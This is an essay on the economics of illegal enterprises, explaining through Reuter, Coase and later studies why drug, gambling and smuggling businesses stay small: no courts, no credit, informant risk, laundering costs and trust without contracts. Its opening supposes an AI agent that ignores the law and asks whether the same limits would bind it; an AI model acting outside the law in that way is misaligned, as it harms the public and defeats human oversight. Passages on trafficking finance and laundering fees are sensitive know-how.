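# Why criminal enterprises stay small, and whether the same limits would hold for AI agents

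## What does a business lose when the law will not serve it?

An illegal enterprise is a business whose product or way of earning money is against the law. Examples include heroin wholesalers, unlicensed bookmakers, loan sharks and gangs that hack computer networks for ransom. Researchers who have studied such businesses closely mostly find them small and short-lived, even where demand is large and markups are high. The main economic explanation is that they have to manage without the courts, banks, auditors and open hiring that lawful firms rely on as they grow. This explanation also bears on the newer question of whether an AI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) that ignored the law would meet the same limits or escape some of them.

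### Why firms exist and where they stop growing

Firms grow large partly because larger scale can lower the cost per unit, a saving economists call economies of scale. A beer vat that holds 10,000 gallons takes less metal per gallon than one that holds 1,000, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter and surface only with the square. Similarly, reaching ten million beer drinkers by television costs less than ten times as much as reaching one million. The economist Peter Reuter used both examples in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, a 1985 National Institute of Justice essay on what happens to a business when its product is illegal.

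If unit costs kept falling as firms grew, one producer would end up with the whole market. In many trades they stop falling because employees shirk and a large group of them is expensive to supervise. Reuter thought this problem mattered most for illegal trades, since nearly all of them are services. Even with heroin, whose price may rise a hundredfold between production and final sale, most of the cost of getting it to the user is pay for the people who distribute it.

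A brewer could in principle buy every hour of labour and every delivery on the open market, one deal at a time. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that businesses hire employees because buying on the market has costs of its own. Coase (1991), in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, listed these as the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting what arrives and settling disputes. They are called transaction costs, and also include the costs of finding a partner and enforcing the deal. Hiring reduces them because an employee agrees once to follow directions within certain limits, which replaces a long series of smaller agreements.

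A firm saves less by taking on more work as it grows, because managing each extra piece costs more and the owner makes more mistakes about where to put people and money. Coase expected both problems to worsen when the work is spread over a wide area or is very varied. The firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. By this reasoning, firms should be larger when dealing with outsiders is more expensive and smaller when managing insiders is more expensive. Illegality raises both costs, so the theory alone does not predict whether it will make a business larger or smaller.

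*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains when a firm does better to buy something than to make it. Buying works well when the supplier's equipment could serve any customer, because either side can deal with someone else. But if one side has invested in something of little use to anyone else, such as a machine that fits a single buyer's product, each party depends on the other and may try to exploit that when conditions change. If both stages of production have one owner, a common boss can settle such disputes. Lawful partners who stay separate can go to court as a last resort, and that possibility limits what each can threaten even if they never sue.

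Williamson thought a big firm could not always do at least as well as a collection of small ones by leaving its units alone and stepping in only when that helps, because this arrangement rests on promises that nobody can enforce. The owner promises to let a unit keep its earnings but also controls the accounts. The unit's managers promise to look after equipment they no longer own, but neglect shows up late and is hard to prove.

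### What lawful firms get from the law

A lawful firm can order goods months ahead or deliver them on credit because a court will enforce the contract. Its property is secure, so it can sensibly buy a plant that takes twenty years to pay for itself. Its legal identity is separate from its owner's, so it can own property, owe debts and sign contracts in its own name, and it carries on when the founder retires or sells. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they put in, so they can reasonably invest in a business run by strangers.

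Audited accounts give a lender some reason to believe a firm's figures. Collateral law lets an airline borrow against its planes and keep flying them, because the lender can claim them if the airline stops paying. A firm can also advertise under a name that trademark law stops others from copying, and it can post jobs publicly and hire people its owner has never met. Reuter used American beer to show how much business depends on such institutions. Just after Prohibition, each city had its own brewers. The national brewers that replaced them needed better storage and transport, but they also needed national advertising, telephones and a banking system that could move money quickly between branches.

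Economists have measured whether courts affect the size of lawful firms. Giacomelli and Menon (2017), in *Does weak contract enforcement affect firm size?*, compared Italian municipalities across the borders of court districts. These borders are a historical legacy and do not follow other political or economic divisions, so any difference is easier to attribute to the courts. Where proceedings were 10% shorter, local firms were 2% larger on average. *The Real Effects of Judicial Enforcement* (2023) used mergers of Italian court districts and found that shorter trials raised employment, apparently by making it easier to borrow. Ponticelli and Alencar found that after a bankruptcy reform in Brazil strengthened the rights of secured lenders, firms in places with less congested courts increased their secured borrowing, investment and output by more than firms elsewhere. Across 44 countries, *Financial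 and Legal Institutions and Firm Size* found that the largest industrial firms were bigger where the legal system was more efficient.

All of these firms had some access to courts, so the figures cannot show how much a business would shrink if it lost them completely. Some evidence also points the other way. Boehm and Oberfield, in *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs* (2020), studied Indian manufacturing plants and found that in states with more congested courts, plants in industries that rely on customized inputs did more steps of production themselves. Coase's reasoning predicts this, because a manager who cannot count on a court to hold a supplier to a contract may prefer to do the work in-house. Bad courts can lead a business to take on more kinds of work even while they hold back its overall growth, so we cannot simply infer that a business without courts will be small.

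### What illegality adds

Reuter started from three consequences of making a product illegal:

1. Courts will not enforce contracts.
2. The authorities may seize the assets of the business at any time, once they have identified it and found them.
3. Everyone who takes part risks arrest and imprisonment.

Paoli (2002) argued similarly in *The paradoxes of organized crime* that illegal businesses operate both without the state and against it. At worst, the Indian manufacturers had little help from the state, and they could respond by hiring more people and building more plant. An illegal entrepreneur who does that creates more witnesses and puts more property where the police might find it.

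Reuter did not think theory settled whether an illegal business should make what it needs or buy it from others. A supplier who becomes an employee is more dependable and probably more loyal, but he also learns more about his employer, who is the one person he can inform on if the police catch him. In practice, Reuter observed very little integration. Heroin importers, wholesalers and retailers dealt with each other at arm's length, and marijuana importers bought their flights from independent operators.

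The three consequences affect some trades more than others. Heroin dealers faced heavy sentences, while people who took bets for illegal lotteries faced light ones. Seizure most hurts businesses that need expensive fixed equipment. Losing formal contracts matters less in a trade like wholesale diamonds than it would in car sales, because lawful diamond dealers already settle very large sales by word of mouth.

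To trace the effects through a business, Reuter named six roles: the entrepreneur, the employee or agent, the supplier, the final customer, the creditor and the regulator. The regulator of an illegal business is the police, which for Reuter included tax agencies and anyone else in government who detects and punishes illegal trade. The entrepreneur deals with all the others, who deal much less with one another.

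His argument assumes that police rank the people in an illegal trade by importance, and that a minor figure can usually stay free by informing on a bigger one. People are therefore mostly in danger from those below them. Employees are the worst threat to the entrepreneur because they know about future deals as well as past ones, whereas the entrepreneur would get little leniency for informing on them. A supplier may name several customers. Customers are numerous, have little loyalty and take few precautions, since the police seldom bother them.

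Criminal entrepreneurs have trouble borrowing mainly because they cannot prove their business is sound. Even those who are careful and profitable have no audited books to show lenders. They can sometimes bribe the police, but where several agencies have jurisdiction, no single agency can sell full protection, and one that openly favours a dealer may attract the others' attention.

The dealings that help a lawful firm grow can therefore also spread knowledge of an illegal one. Advertising is the clearest example. An illegal business that made its name well known would show the police that it was worth pursuing, and it could not stop a rival from using the same name.

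### Illegal enterprises and criminal organizations

Illegal markets are distinct from the groups famous for crime, though popular accounts of organized crime tend to treat them as the same thing. *In the Shadow* (Beckert and Wehinger, 2011) defines a market as regular, voluntary exchange for money under competition, and calls it illegal when the product, its sale, or the way it is produced or sold breaks the law. Its examples include banned drugs, stolen and forged goods, and human organs, which people may donate but in almost all countries may not sell. Business fraud need not involve an illegal market, but a business that makes its money by fraud is still an illegal enterprise.

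A criminal organization is a lasting group with members and rules that lives at least partly from crime, but it need not run any particular business. Paoli argued that the term "organized crime" had come to cover both these groups and the trade in illegal goods, and that people had wrongly concluded that large organizations must supply the goods. In her account, small, changing partnerships supply most of them. Illegal markets did not produce the large criminal organizations that do exist, such as the Sicilian Cosa Nostra, the Chinese Triads and the Japanese Yakuza. The Sicilian and Calabrian groups go back to the middle of the nineteenth century, and the Chinese society from which the Triads descend goes back to about 1760, well before the modern drug trade.

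These groups also do not usually trade as single firms. The Calabrian 'Ndrangheta consists of about ninety families, each free to plan its own ventures, and members often go into business with outsiders. Mafias also do things no ordinary firm does, such as selling protection and claiming authority over a territory. A mafia's total membership is therefore a poor measure of the size of any business its members run. Paoli allowed one exception to the rule that illegal suppliers are small. Large lawful companies sometimes sell through illegal channels, as in the wholesale smuggling of cigarettes and arms, but they grew large in the legal economy first.

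### Three measures of size, and the exact claim

An illegal business can be small by one measure, such as the number of people involved, and large by another. Paoli reports that 54% of German organized-crime investigations between 1991 and 1999 involved fewer than ten suspects, and only 7% involved more than fifty. These figures cover only the people police investigated, so they may leave out part of a business or combine several.

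Turnover, the money a business takes in, is harder to establish because nobody publishes accounts. Beckert and Wehinger cite a United Nations estimate of $322 billion for world retail drug sales in 2003, but warn that other researchers often consider the higher figures of this kind much exaggerated. The estimate also covers a whole market, which could be made up of thousands of tiny sellers. The third measure, harm, may have little to do with the other two. A handful of people selling fake medicine could injure far more customers than a large gambling business.

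Reuter's argument applies most directly to the number of people in an illegal business, since each of them can inform on it. It applies less directly to turnover, through the lack of credit and advertising. It gives hardly any reason to expect a small illegal business to do little harm.

Reuter asked whether the small firms he and Jonathan Rubinstein had found in New York's illegal gambling and loansharking were peculiar to that city. He concluded that illegality in general makes enterprises smaller, more local, less diversified and shorter-lived than they would otherwise be. He set no upper limit on their size and said he could not quantify any single factor. He also accepted that some illegal markets had come under central control, especially where police authority was centralized.

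An illegal business should therefore be compared with legal businesses in the same trade. Reuter did not expect today's conspicuous national breweries to survive if beer became illegal again, and he thought a legal marijuana industry might come to look like the tobacco industry. A bookmaking business with ten employees supports his argument only if legal bookmakers are larger. A drug business with several hundred employees would not refute it if a legal seller of the same drug would employ thousands.

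## How small are criminal enterprises, and how do we know?

Reuter and Rubinstein did their New York research in the 1970s. Their report, *Illegal Gambling in New York* (National Institute of Justice, 1982), drew on the account books of illegal businesses, which outsiders seldom see.

### Betting and loansharking in New York

At the time, most American law enforcement agencies believed that the Mafia ran illegal gambling as a monopoly. The belief came from a Senate committee under Estes Kefauver, which held hearings in the early 1950s. Its staff asked local officials who ran gambling in their towns, but did not check their answers or work out what such operations cost and earned. A presidential commission endorsed the conclusion in 1967, and officials were still repeating it at hearings in 1976.

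Reuter and Rubinstein reasoned that a monopoly ought to show up in financial records. Profits would collect in whatever part of the trade the monopolist controlled, and newcomers would have trouble getting in. The New York police had kept a large volume of records seized in raids between 1965 and 1977, scattered across five storerooms, while police in other cities routinely destroyed such records once a case was over. The researchers also used police files and interviews with detectives and informants. The FBI refused to help, and the few wiretaps the researchers obtained were of little use because most had only partial transcripts.

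The best financial data concern the numbers game, an illegal lottery in which a bettor chooses up to three digits and can win 600 times the stake. Collectors take the bets, middlemen called controllers gather them, and a "bank" keeps the accounts and bears the risk. In a sample of 53 banks, the average bank took about $2 million a year in bets and the largest took $17 million. The average bank made a gross profit of about $100,000. After paying two clerks, an office manager, rent, lawyers and interest, its owner would have had about $52,500 left.

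Most bookmakers worked in partnerships and rarely had five or more clerks. Some took $1 million a week in bets but paid most of it back to winners. The usual estimate of the margin on sports bets was 4.4%. After sharing profits with runners (agents who brought in customers) and absorbing bad debts and cheating by clerks, even a well-run business kept only 0.5% to 1% of the money bet. In 1967 the police listed 58 separate bookmaking operations, none with more than 10% of the estimated total.

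Getting into the business was fairly easy. Heavy bettors became runners to work off their debts, and runners became bookmakers when they could raise some capital. One man who had collected numbers slips in lower Manhattan found four banks operating within two blocks. A group of 12 to 15 major bookmakers once tried to fix prices by announcing worse odds on baseball at the start of a season. They lost so much business to bookmakers offering the old terms that they gave up within three weeks.

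For loansharking (lending at illegal interest rates) the data were less complete, and Reuter and Rubinstein concluded only that central control was unlikely.

Some of their results fit the theory less well. The researchers expected larger numbers banks to be less profitable, because an owner would find many employees harder to watch. Larger banks were if anything slightly more profitable, though the difference could have been chance, so the accounts do not show that the difficulty of supervising employees kept these banks small. The researchers also learned little about how long banks lasted, because they could rarely be sure that two raids at different times had hit the same bank. Their evidence that enterprises were short-lived comes mainly from bookmakers, who often ran into financial or legal trouble and went to work as runners for someone else.

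The head counts also depend on who is counted as part of the firm. Many collectors for numbers banks did not know which bank received their bets, and some apparently set their own payout rates. Reuter and Rubinstein thought collectors were more like independent retailers than employees. Counting them as employees would make the banks much larger.

### Drug dealers and smugglers

Research on other illegal trades also mostly describes small groups, though exact counts are rare. *Financial risk management strategies of small to medium illicit drug enterprises* cites fieldwork showing that most retail and low-level wholesale drug businesses are relatively small, along with a few documented cases of large hierarchies. In *A prevention approach to undocumented forms of migration across the Mediterranean Sea*, an Italian prosecutor estimated that the Tunisian and Italian groups that smuggled migrants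 by boat had four to six people each.

In *The market for human smuggling*, Campana (2026) found the same pattern more widely, with independent local operators teaming up for a while in a trade that newcomers can enter easily. Reuter and Tonry (2020) report in *Organized Crime* that smuggling businesses stay small even on the US-Mexico border and in Sicily, where much larger criminal organizations are active.

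Interviews reported in *A qualitative analysis of transitions to heroin injection in Kenya* suggest that the heroin supply, once concentrated among a few suppliers, had broken up into small, improvised operations. Ndolo, a dealer in Mombasa who used to sell abroad for Pakistani smugglers, described buying ten grams with his own money and finding someone to sell it for him. He said the drug "companies" people talked about "are not real companies".

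If size is dangerous, police should catch dealers in big organizations sooner. Bouchard and Ouellet (2011), in *Is Small Beautiful?*, tested this on 112 imprisoned men who had dealt drugs in the three years before they went to prison. They modeled how each characteristic of a dealer changed his chance of arrest at any given moment while he was still free. The size of his organization made no difference. Dealers with a larger core network of criminal contacts went longer before being arrested, and dealing cocaine was riskier than dealing cannabis.

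Everyone in this sample had ended up in prison, so the study cannot show whether some kinds of organization keep dealers out of prison. It also measured how long individuals went before arrest, and a business may carry on after one of its dealers is jailed. Perhaps only unusually careful people manage to build larger organizations, and their skill could hide the danger that size adds. Even so, the study directly tested whether larger organizations are riskier and found no sign that they are.

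### Nine markets compared

*A budding science of illegal markets* (Caulkins, 2026) offers the widest comparison of illegal markets. It draws on a workshop at the research organization RAND, where 17 experts described nine markets: drugs, tobacco, firearms, counterfeit goods, money laundering, commercial sex, human smuggling, illegal fishing and wildlife trafficking. They also filled in a grid of 53 characteristics for each market. The findings are therefore expert judgments rather than counts of firms. The organizers chose markets that were large, important or well studied, and Caulkins offers his conclusions only as hypotheses about illegal markets in general.

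The nine markets differed in most respects, including violence and profit margins. But in nearly all of them, the typical supplier was a sole owner or a small partnership that paid people by the task. Monopoly power was rare and tended to be local.

Caulkins connects the small size of these businesses with how little they spend on research, branding and marketing. All three require spending a lot now for income later, which corporations do better than small partnerships. Drug sellers sometimes stamp a name on their product, but rivals can copy the stamp and buyers do not trust it. The "chemists" whom traffickers hire mostly find new drugs and methods by searching the internet. But these businesses quickly adopt other people's inventions, such as encrypted phones, cryptocurrencies and delivery drones.

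Causation could also run the other way, since a business that cannot protect a brand has less to gain from growing. Caulkins himself suggests that small size may result from the difficulty of maintaining complicated relationships without courts.

Most of the exceptions had a government's protection or a lawful use for their equipment. Some illegal fishing operations use large refrigerated ships, and some counterfeiters own factories, but these ships and factories can also do legal work, so owning them does not prove a crime. The United Wa State Army in Myanmar, which some have called the largest drug producer in Southeast Asia, has 20,000 to 30,000 soldiers. Caulkins treats it as effectively a state and leaves markets with state participants for separate study. That limit is reasonable, but it excludes some of the largest suppliers from the comparison.

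### Who gets counted

Police handled most of this evidence at some point, and their records can be misleading. In New York, gamblers who had bribed officers paid other people to be arrested in their place, and some of these stand-ins appeared in police files as important figures. Reuter and Rubinstein eventually gave up trying to identify the middle ranks of gambling operations.

Investigators also have reason to treat unconnected criminals as one organization, because catching the head of a crime ring counts for more than catching a string of separate bookmakers. Around 1950 the exposure of a Brooklyn bookmaker named Harry Gross seemed to reveal a vast gambling ring, though most of his associates took bets on the scale of a corner bar and had joined together only because the police demanded bribes. After Gross fell, the others went on taking bets as before. Writers on crime could be just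 as credulous. Reuter and Tonry cite a well-known 1969 book that apparently took seriously the gangster Meyer Lansky's boast, "We're bigger than General Motors."

These errors make criminal businesses look larger than they are, but a study can also underestimate their size by missing large firms that never get caught. Reuter and Rubinstein learned from an informant about a telephone betting office in Brooklyn, run by a middle-ranking Mafia member, that had stayed at the same address for at least ten years. As far as the informant knew, the police had never raided it, so a sample of seized records would leave out one of the most stable businesses the two researchers heard of. The largest betting office in the city had also kept the same operator for over a decade, despite many arrests.

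Researchers can use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, to estimate how many people the police miss. If officers seldom arrest the same dealer twice, there must be many dealers they have never arrested. Bouchard and Tremblay (2005), in *Risks of Arrest Across Drug Markets*, applied the method to 35,297 drug arrests in Quebec. The New York study includes a roughly equivalent comparison. Of 197 gambling defendants in federal court, only 29 also appeared in the city police's file of known gamblers. The two agencies were apparently watching mostly different people, so there were probably many whom neither had noticed. These comparisons help estimate how many people were missed, but not whether those people worked alone or for one big firm.

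Prices give better evidence on that point because they do not depend on whom the police catch. A New York bettor who could call as many as 15 bookmakers regularly found point spreads (the handicap given to the weaker team) that differed by one and a half or two points on the same game. He made a large and steady income by betting on both sides with different bookmakers. These differences, along with the failed price-fixing, are hard to reconcile with a very large hidden firm controlling the market, but they do not rule out a fairly large firm with a modest share.

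### The same trade when it is legal

Comparing illegal bookmakers with legal ones in the 1970s does not obviously support Reuter's claim. Nevada had 27 licensed sports bookmakers at the end of 1979, and they recorded $256 million in bets that year, an average of roughly $10 million each. New York's biggest illegal bookmakers took more, at $1 million a week.

Nevada is a poor model of an unrestricted legal trade. Until December 1974 a federal tax took 10% of every bet, more than twice a bookmaker's usual margin. After the government cut the tax to 2%, recorded betting rose more than sixfold within a year. Many people also believed licensed bookmakers left bets off their books.

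More recent legalizations show a clearer change. Caulkins observes that illegal drug sellers have introduced few major new products since 1970, but legal cannabis companies soon offered vapes, drinks and lotions. Sports betting companies offered many new kinds of bet after a 2018 Supreme Court ruling opened the way to legalization across the United States. These examples support his point about research and marketing more directly than the claim about size, because they show changes in product ranges, not in staff or turnover.

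American brewers became national companies only some time after Prohibition, so comparing a bootlegger of 1925 with a brewer of today would attribute to the law a difference in size that came partly from technology.

### Where the pattern is weakest

Seized accounts, interviews and expert judgment from several countries and decades are good evidence that groups selling to ordinary customers are small. We know much less about the people further up the supply chain. In his *Epilogue* to a collection on drug markets, Reuter noted that researchers knew a good deal about who sold cocaine and heroin on the street in a few American cities, but had done much less work on high-level trafficking.

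Turnover in illegal drug markets is also uncertain. Kilmer, in *Stability and turbulence in illegal drug markets*, estimates that retail drug spending in the United States alone is probably more than $100 billion a year. Cocaine sells for $20,000 a kilogram when it enters North America or Europe, so one courier can carry $2 million worth in the trunk of a car. A wholesaler with a handful of employees could therefore take in more money than a lawful company with hundreds.

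New York may also have been an unusually hard place to control. It had five district attorneys and was thought to have five Mafia families, while no other big American city was thought to have more than one. Reuter accepted that the Kefauver evidence showed central control of bookmaking in Miami, based on corruption and a monopoly of the wire service that carried racing results. The sociologist William Chambliss did fieldwork in Seattle in the 1960s and found that a network of police, politicians and criminals controlled illegal gambling there and had no connection with the Mafia.

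## Why is it hard for an illegal business to borrow, be sold or outlive its founder?

Almost anyone who could raise some cash could enter New York's illegal betting trade, but few built anything large. One reason, Reuter suggested, is that outsiders will rarely lend to an illegal business, so it has to grow out of its own profits. This would be true even if the police never singled out big operators. He thought the lack of outside credit might shape illegal markets more than anything else.

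### Why lenders stay away

Audited accounts show a lender whether a firm still has the assets it has pledged and how likely it is to pay on time. An illegal business keeps few records, because the police could use them as evidence. Even if it kept good ones, no reputable auditor would risk signing them. Reuter thought underground auditing would probably fail too. An underground auditor would learn a great deal about many businesses, which would make him an ideal informant, and the reputation he needed to get work would help the police find him.

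A lender can lend without good accounts if he can take something valuable when the borrower fails to pay, as a bank can take an airline's planes. Someone who lends to a smuggler cannot use a court to collect, and the smuggler has good reason to hide whatever he bought with the money. The lender could hold the goods himself, but then the smuggler could not use them. If the smuggler kept them, the lender would have to get involved in running the business to keep watch on them.

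Repayment also depends on one person. If the owner dies or goes to prison, the lender may not know who has taken over, and the successor can say that the old boss's debts are not his.

Lenders usually deal with risk by charging more interest. This works badly with illegal businesses because lenders cannot tell a cautious criminal from a reckless one. A rate that covers the average borrower's risk is too high for the safest borrowers, who stop borrowing and leave the lender with riskier ones. Economists call this adverse selection.

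Suppose half of the bookmakers who want a one-year loan are careful and have a 10% chance of defaulting, the other half have a 50% chance, and the lender recovers nothing from a default. On average, 30% of the loans fail. The lender must recover all his money from the 70% who repay, so he has to charge about 43% interest to break even. Careful bookmakers would pay only 11% if they could prove they were careful, because 90% of them repay. A careful bookmaker who expects to make 30% on the borrowed money would accept a loan at 11% but not at 43%. Once careful bookmakers like him drop out, half of the remaining borrowers default and the break-even rate rises to 100%. Few businesses can pay that, so lending may stop almost entirely.

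Selling a share of the business is even harder, because an investor's return depends on profits that only the manager can count, whereas a lender knows what sum he should get back. Partners who all work in the business can watch one another, though they may need more written records than is safe. Reuter described one way round this for bookmakers, in which each partner could pick a few bettors and check at the end of the day that the managing partner had recorded their bets correctly. Such checks take time, and they are little use to an investor who wants to stay away from the business. Companies that raise money lawfully and then break the law avoid this problem, because investors deal with what looks like an ordinary firm.

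### Growing only from profit

Suppose an illegal business starts with 100,000 of its owner's money, earns 20% a year and reinvests all of it. After five years it has about 249,000. A legal competitor starts with the same sum and also earns 20% on its assets, but it borrows twice its own capital at 8% interest. In the first year it invests 300,000, earns 60,000 and pays 16,000 in interest. The remaining 44,000 is a 44% return on the owner's money.

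If the lawful firm keeps borrowing in the same proportion, after five years its owner has about 619,000 and the firm controls assets of about 1.86 million, more than seven times as much as the illegal business controls. To match those assets without borrowing, the illegal business would have to earn about 79% a year. The comparison leaves out tax, which would favour the illegal business, and bad years, when debt makes losses worse. In a year with no earnings, the lawful firm would still owe interest equal to 16% of its owner's money.

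Some illegal trades earn enough to make up for the lack of loans. Reuter made an exception for heroin importing, where each successful deal might double a dealer's capital. Seven such deals in a row would multiply it by 128, so credit would matter little. Cocaine prices rise just as steeply. Antonopoulos, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Financing of Organised Crime*, report that a kilogram costing about €2,700 in South America sold for €10,400 in the Caribbean and €41,000 to wholesalers in Britain.

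These markups have to cover transport, bribes and lost loads, and one failed deal can put a dealer out of business. If each deal had a 10% chance of ending in arrest or seizure, fewer than half of dealers would complete seven in a row.

A numbers bank, which runs an illegal lottery, grows much more slowly. It needs a cash reserve to cover days when a heavily backed number wins, and it has trouble collecting what its agents owe. Reuter put the necessary reserve at perhaps six months of gross earnings. The average New York bank had a gross profit of about $100,000 a year, so it would need about $50,000, nearly as much as its owner took home annually. To double the bank's size, the owner might first have to save another $50,000.

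We should therefore expect the lack of loans to hold back betting businesses much more than drug importers. But most of the drug businesses researchers have been able to study are small too, so the lack of loans cannot fully explain why illegal businesses stay small.

### Credit from suppliers

Drug dealers do get credit, mostly from their suppliers. Antonopoulos and colleagues compared how traffickers financed cocaine deals in seven European countries, drawing partly on interviews with criminals and experts. They found that street dealers commonly received cocaine on consignment, paying for it only after they sold it. Large traffickers did too, once they had dealt with each other for long enough. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, could get huge shipments without paying in advance. It had made its contacts in the heroin trade in the 1990s and then built a reputation for paying its debts.

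In other large deals the buyer helps to finance the supplier. He usually pays half in advance, which shows that he is serious and helps to cover transport and bribes. In one Greek case, the buyers paid $4.1 million for a shipment of between 1.5 and 3.2 tonnes of cocaine. They paid $1.35 million before loading, the same amount for delivery and transit, and the remaining $1.4 million after the cocaine arrived. Paying in stages limits how much either side can lose if the other cheats.

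New partners usually pay cash up front and get a lower price in return. When a supplier gives credit, a trusted contact may vouch for the buyer, and some suppliers take a hostage as security. Debtors who fail to pay may face violence, though large traffickers who trust each other may agree new terms instead. In Estonia creditors first impose penalties, typically interest of around 20% on the deal. One British trafficker who had been in prison restarted his business by buying cocaine on credit from an old associate, who at first charged him a higher price that was effectively interest.

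Suppliers can lend where a bank cannot because they know the trade and often know the borrower. A supplier can see how quickly a dealer sells one load and comes back for the next, so he needs the dealer's accounts less. He can also lend a little at first and more as the dealer proves reliable. Lending adds little to the risk that the dealer will inform on him, since the dealer already knows who he is. This credit can be substantial. A dealer who pays a third of the price up front has two units of borrowed stock for every one of his own, the same proportion as the lawful firm in the example above.

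However, consignment only finances stock that the dealer will soon sell, not equipment or a new operation, which can be expensive to set up. Antonopoulos and colleagues report that cocaine traffickers opening a new shipping route have to send several containers of legal goods first, and that creating a shipping company can cost $1.5 million. A dealer's credit also depends on people who know him personally, so it may not help him much if he moves into a new city or a different trade.

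Some money does come from outsiders. In several of the countries, lawful business owners invested in cocaine trafficking for a share of the profits and took no part in the smuggling. Reuter had thought such investments especially open to cheating, but evidently that risk doesn't always deter investors. Criminal groups also pool their money for a shipment, which spreads the risk. An investor may find it easier to check the result of one shipment than the profits of a whole business, because he can find out how much cocaine arrived and what it sells for.

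These arrangements let a small group handle a very large deal without hiring more people or merging with its partners. Credit can therefore increase an illegal business's revenue with almost no increase in headcount.

### Selling the business or passing it on

The owner of a legal firm can sell it as a running business, including its equipment, staff and goodwill (the value of customers' habit of coming back). In an illegal business, the equipment usually contributes little to the profit, and customers tend to be loyal to the agent they deal with, who may leave and take the customers too.

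A buyer also has to worry that the staff will try to take over by force. Reuter reasoned that only someone with a reputation like the seller's for honesty and for controlling violence could safely buy the business. Few people have such a reputation, so the business is worth little on the open market. He thought this helped explain why illegal businesses often pass to relatives.

A brand could in principle make customers loyal to the business itself. Some numbers banks in Chicago put the names of well-known rock groups on their betting slips, but Reuter regarded such brands as exceptions. Rivals can copy a name, so someone who bought the business for its brand might get nothing for the money.

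If the business ends when its founder leaves, it can grow only as large as one person can make it in one career. That career may start late, because the founder has to save the initial capital, and may end early if the founder is imprisoned or murdered.

An owner who expects to lose his business early also has less reason to invest in it. Suppose an expansion costs 100,000 and brings in 30,000 a year. A lawful owner gets the money back in under four years and can sell the business at any time. Now suppose an illegal owner has a one-in-four chance each year of going to prison and losing the business before he collects that year's income. On average he would collect only 90,000 from the expansion, so it is not worth making.

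Owners near retirement have even less reason to invest in the business. Reuter expected them to put more of their profits into legal assets they could leave to their heirs. This risked a tax investigation, but he thought the risk was small because American prosecutors brought no more than 3,500 criminal tax indictments a year in the late 1970s.

Antonopoulos and colleagues found that some leading cocaine traffickers kept running their businesses from prison through relatives and trusted associates. They also paid legal costs for arrested employees and supported their families, partly to keep them quiet. These businesses survived the founder's arrest, but he was still in charge. Likewise, New York's largest betting office had lasted for over a decade but had not yet lost its operator.

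### The cost of holding and laundering cash

A business that depends on its own profits has to store and move them. Drug traffickers mostly use cash because the authorities can intercept bank transfers, but cash is expensive to handle. According to Antonopoulos and colleagues, people who counted and collected money in Britain earned €400 to €650 a day, or 2% to 3% of an international transaction. A courier cost about €1,000 a trip.

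Traffickers also have trouble getting the cash into a bank. Mexico has restricted deposits of US dollars since 2010, and the usual limit for an individual is $4,000 a month, according to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. A Mexican group that sells drugs in the United States therefore has good reason to pay a launderer, who disguises the money's origin and delivers it in a form the group can use.

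Some launderers now charge very little to launder drug cash. Mavrellis (2023), in written testimony to Congress, said that professional launderers usually charged 10% to 15%, but that Chinese networks charged between nothing and 6%. Urben (2023), a former supervisor at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, said the Chinese groups charged 1% to 2% and could pay out immediately. A bulletin from ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, cites a 2022 Treasury example in which the broker took 2%. These networks can afford low fees because they make most of their money by selling the dollars to Chinese citizens who want to get round their country's currency controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) cites Treasury reports that some networks will pay the client even if thieves or the police take the cash.

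Other criminals still pay much more. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes a Maryland man who usually took 20% or more of the money he moved for romance and investment scammers. People who openly sell stolen or otherwise criminal cryptocurrency as such sometimes have to accept 10% to 20% less than the normal price, according to an analysis by the blockchain-tracing firm Chainalysis, republished by Asia Times in January 2026. The discount compensates buyers for the risk of prosecution or seizure.

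A laundering fee can take a large part of the profit because the launderer charges it on all the money he handles. Suppose a trafficker keeps 20% of his takings as profit but has to launder all of them because he pays suppliers abroad with the rest. A 10% fee would cost him half his profit, and a 2% fee would cost him a tenth. New York's bookmakers kept at most 1% of the money bet, so they could not have paid even a 2% fee on all of it. They had much less to launder, though, because they could pay winners with the cash they took from losers.

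For drug traffickers who can use the cheapest launderers, this limit on growth is probably weaker than it was a few years ago. Clean money can also give them some of what an illegal business lacks. Antonopoulos and colleagues found that traffickers used lawful companies to finance later shipments and as a reserve in case the police seized a load. In Italy and Spain, some groups lent at high interest to companies in financial trouble and gradually took them over when the owners could not repay, which gave the groups businesses with a history and a good name.

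## How do criminals keep agreements without courts?

A supplier who delivers cocaine on credit cannot sue a buyer who doesn't pay. Such credit is still common, so suppliers must have other ways to enforce payment. Some of the substitutes criminals use for contract law work only among a few people who know each other well, while others let thousands of strangers trade.

### Repeated dealing

Suppose a dealer takes stock on credit for 30 and sells it for 40. If he pays his supplier, he keeps 10. If he disappears with the money, he keeps all 40, but the supplier never deals with him again.

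Let δ be the chance, after each deal, that the relationship continues to another one. An honest dealer makes 10 now and can expect 10δ from the next deal, 10δ² from the one after that, and so on. The total comes to 10/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

profit per deal / (1 − δ) ≥ gain from cheating once.

In this example δ has to be at least 0.75. If there is a 30% chance that an arrest will end the relationship before the next deal, δ is only 0.7 and honesty is worth about 33. The dealer gains more by taking the 40, and a supplier who realizes this won't give him credit. The police can therefore stop two people from trusting each other without arresting either of them, as long as both think an arrest is likely enough.

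Paying part of the price in advance makes cheating less tempting. If the dealer puts down 15, he gains only 25 by running off, and δ needs to be only 0.6. But this uses up cash, which many illegal businesses are short of.

An unusually large deal makes cheating more tempting. A dealer who has always paid for loads worth 30 may steal one worth 300, because the profits he expects from later, smaller deals have not grown. A business that wants to expand quickly therefore cannot rely on the trust it built through small deals. Someone about to retire is also a bad risk, since he has no later deals to lose.

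### Reputation, relatives and hostages

Someone who cheats loses more if other people hear about it. Suppose the dealer buys from each of three suppliers once a month, and all of them will drop him if he cheats any one. He then earns more by staying honest once δ reaches 0.5. But if he can cheat all three in the same month, he gains 120, and δ has to reach 0.75 again to keep him honest. Reputation therefore gives little protection against someone who plans to cheat everyone at once and leave.

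For reputation to discourage cheating, news of the cheating also has to spread. Lawful traders can complain openly about a customer who does not pay, but a cocaine supplier who did so would give the police evidence. Reputation therefore works best in small circles.

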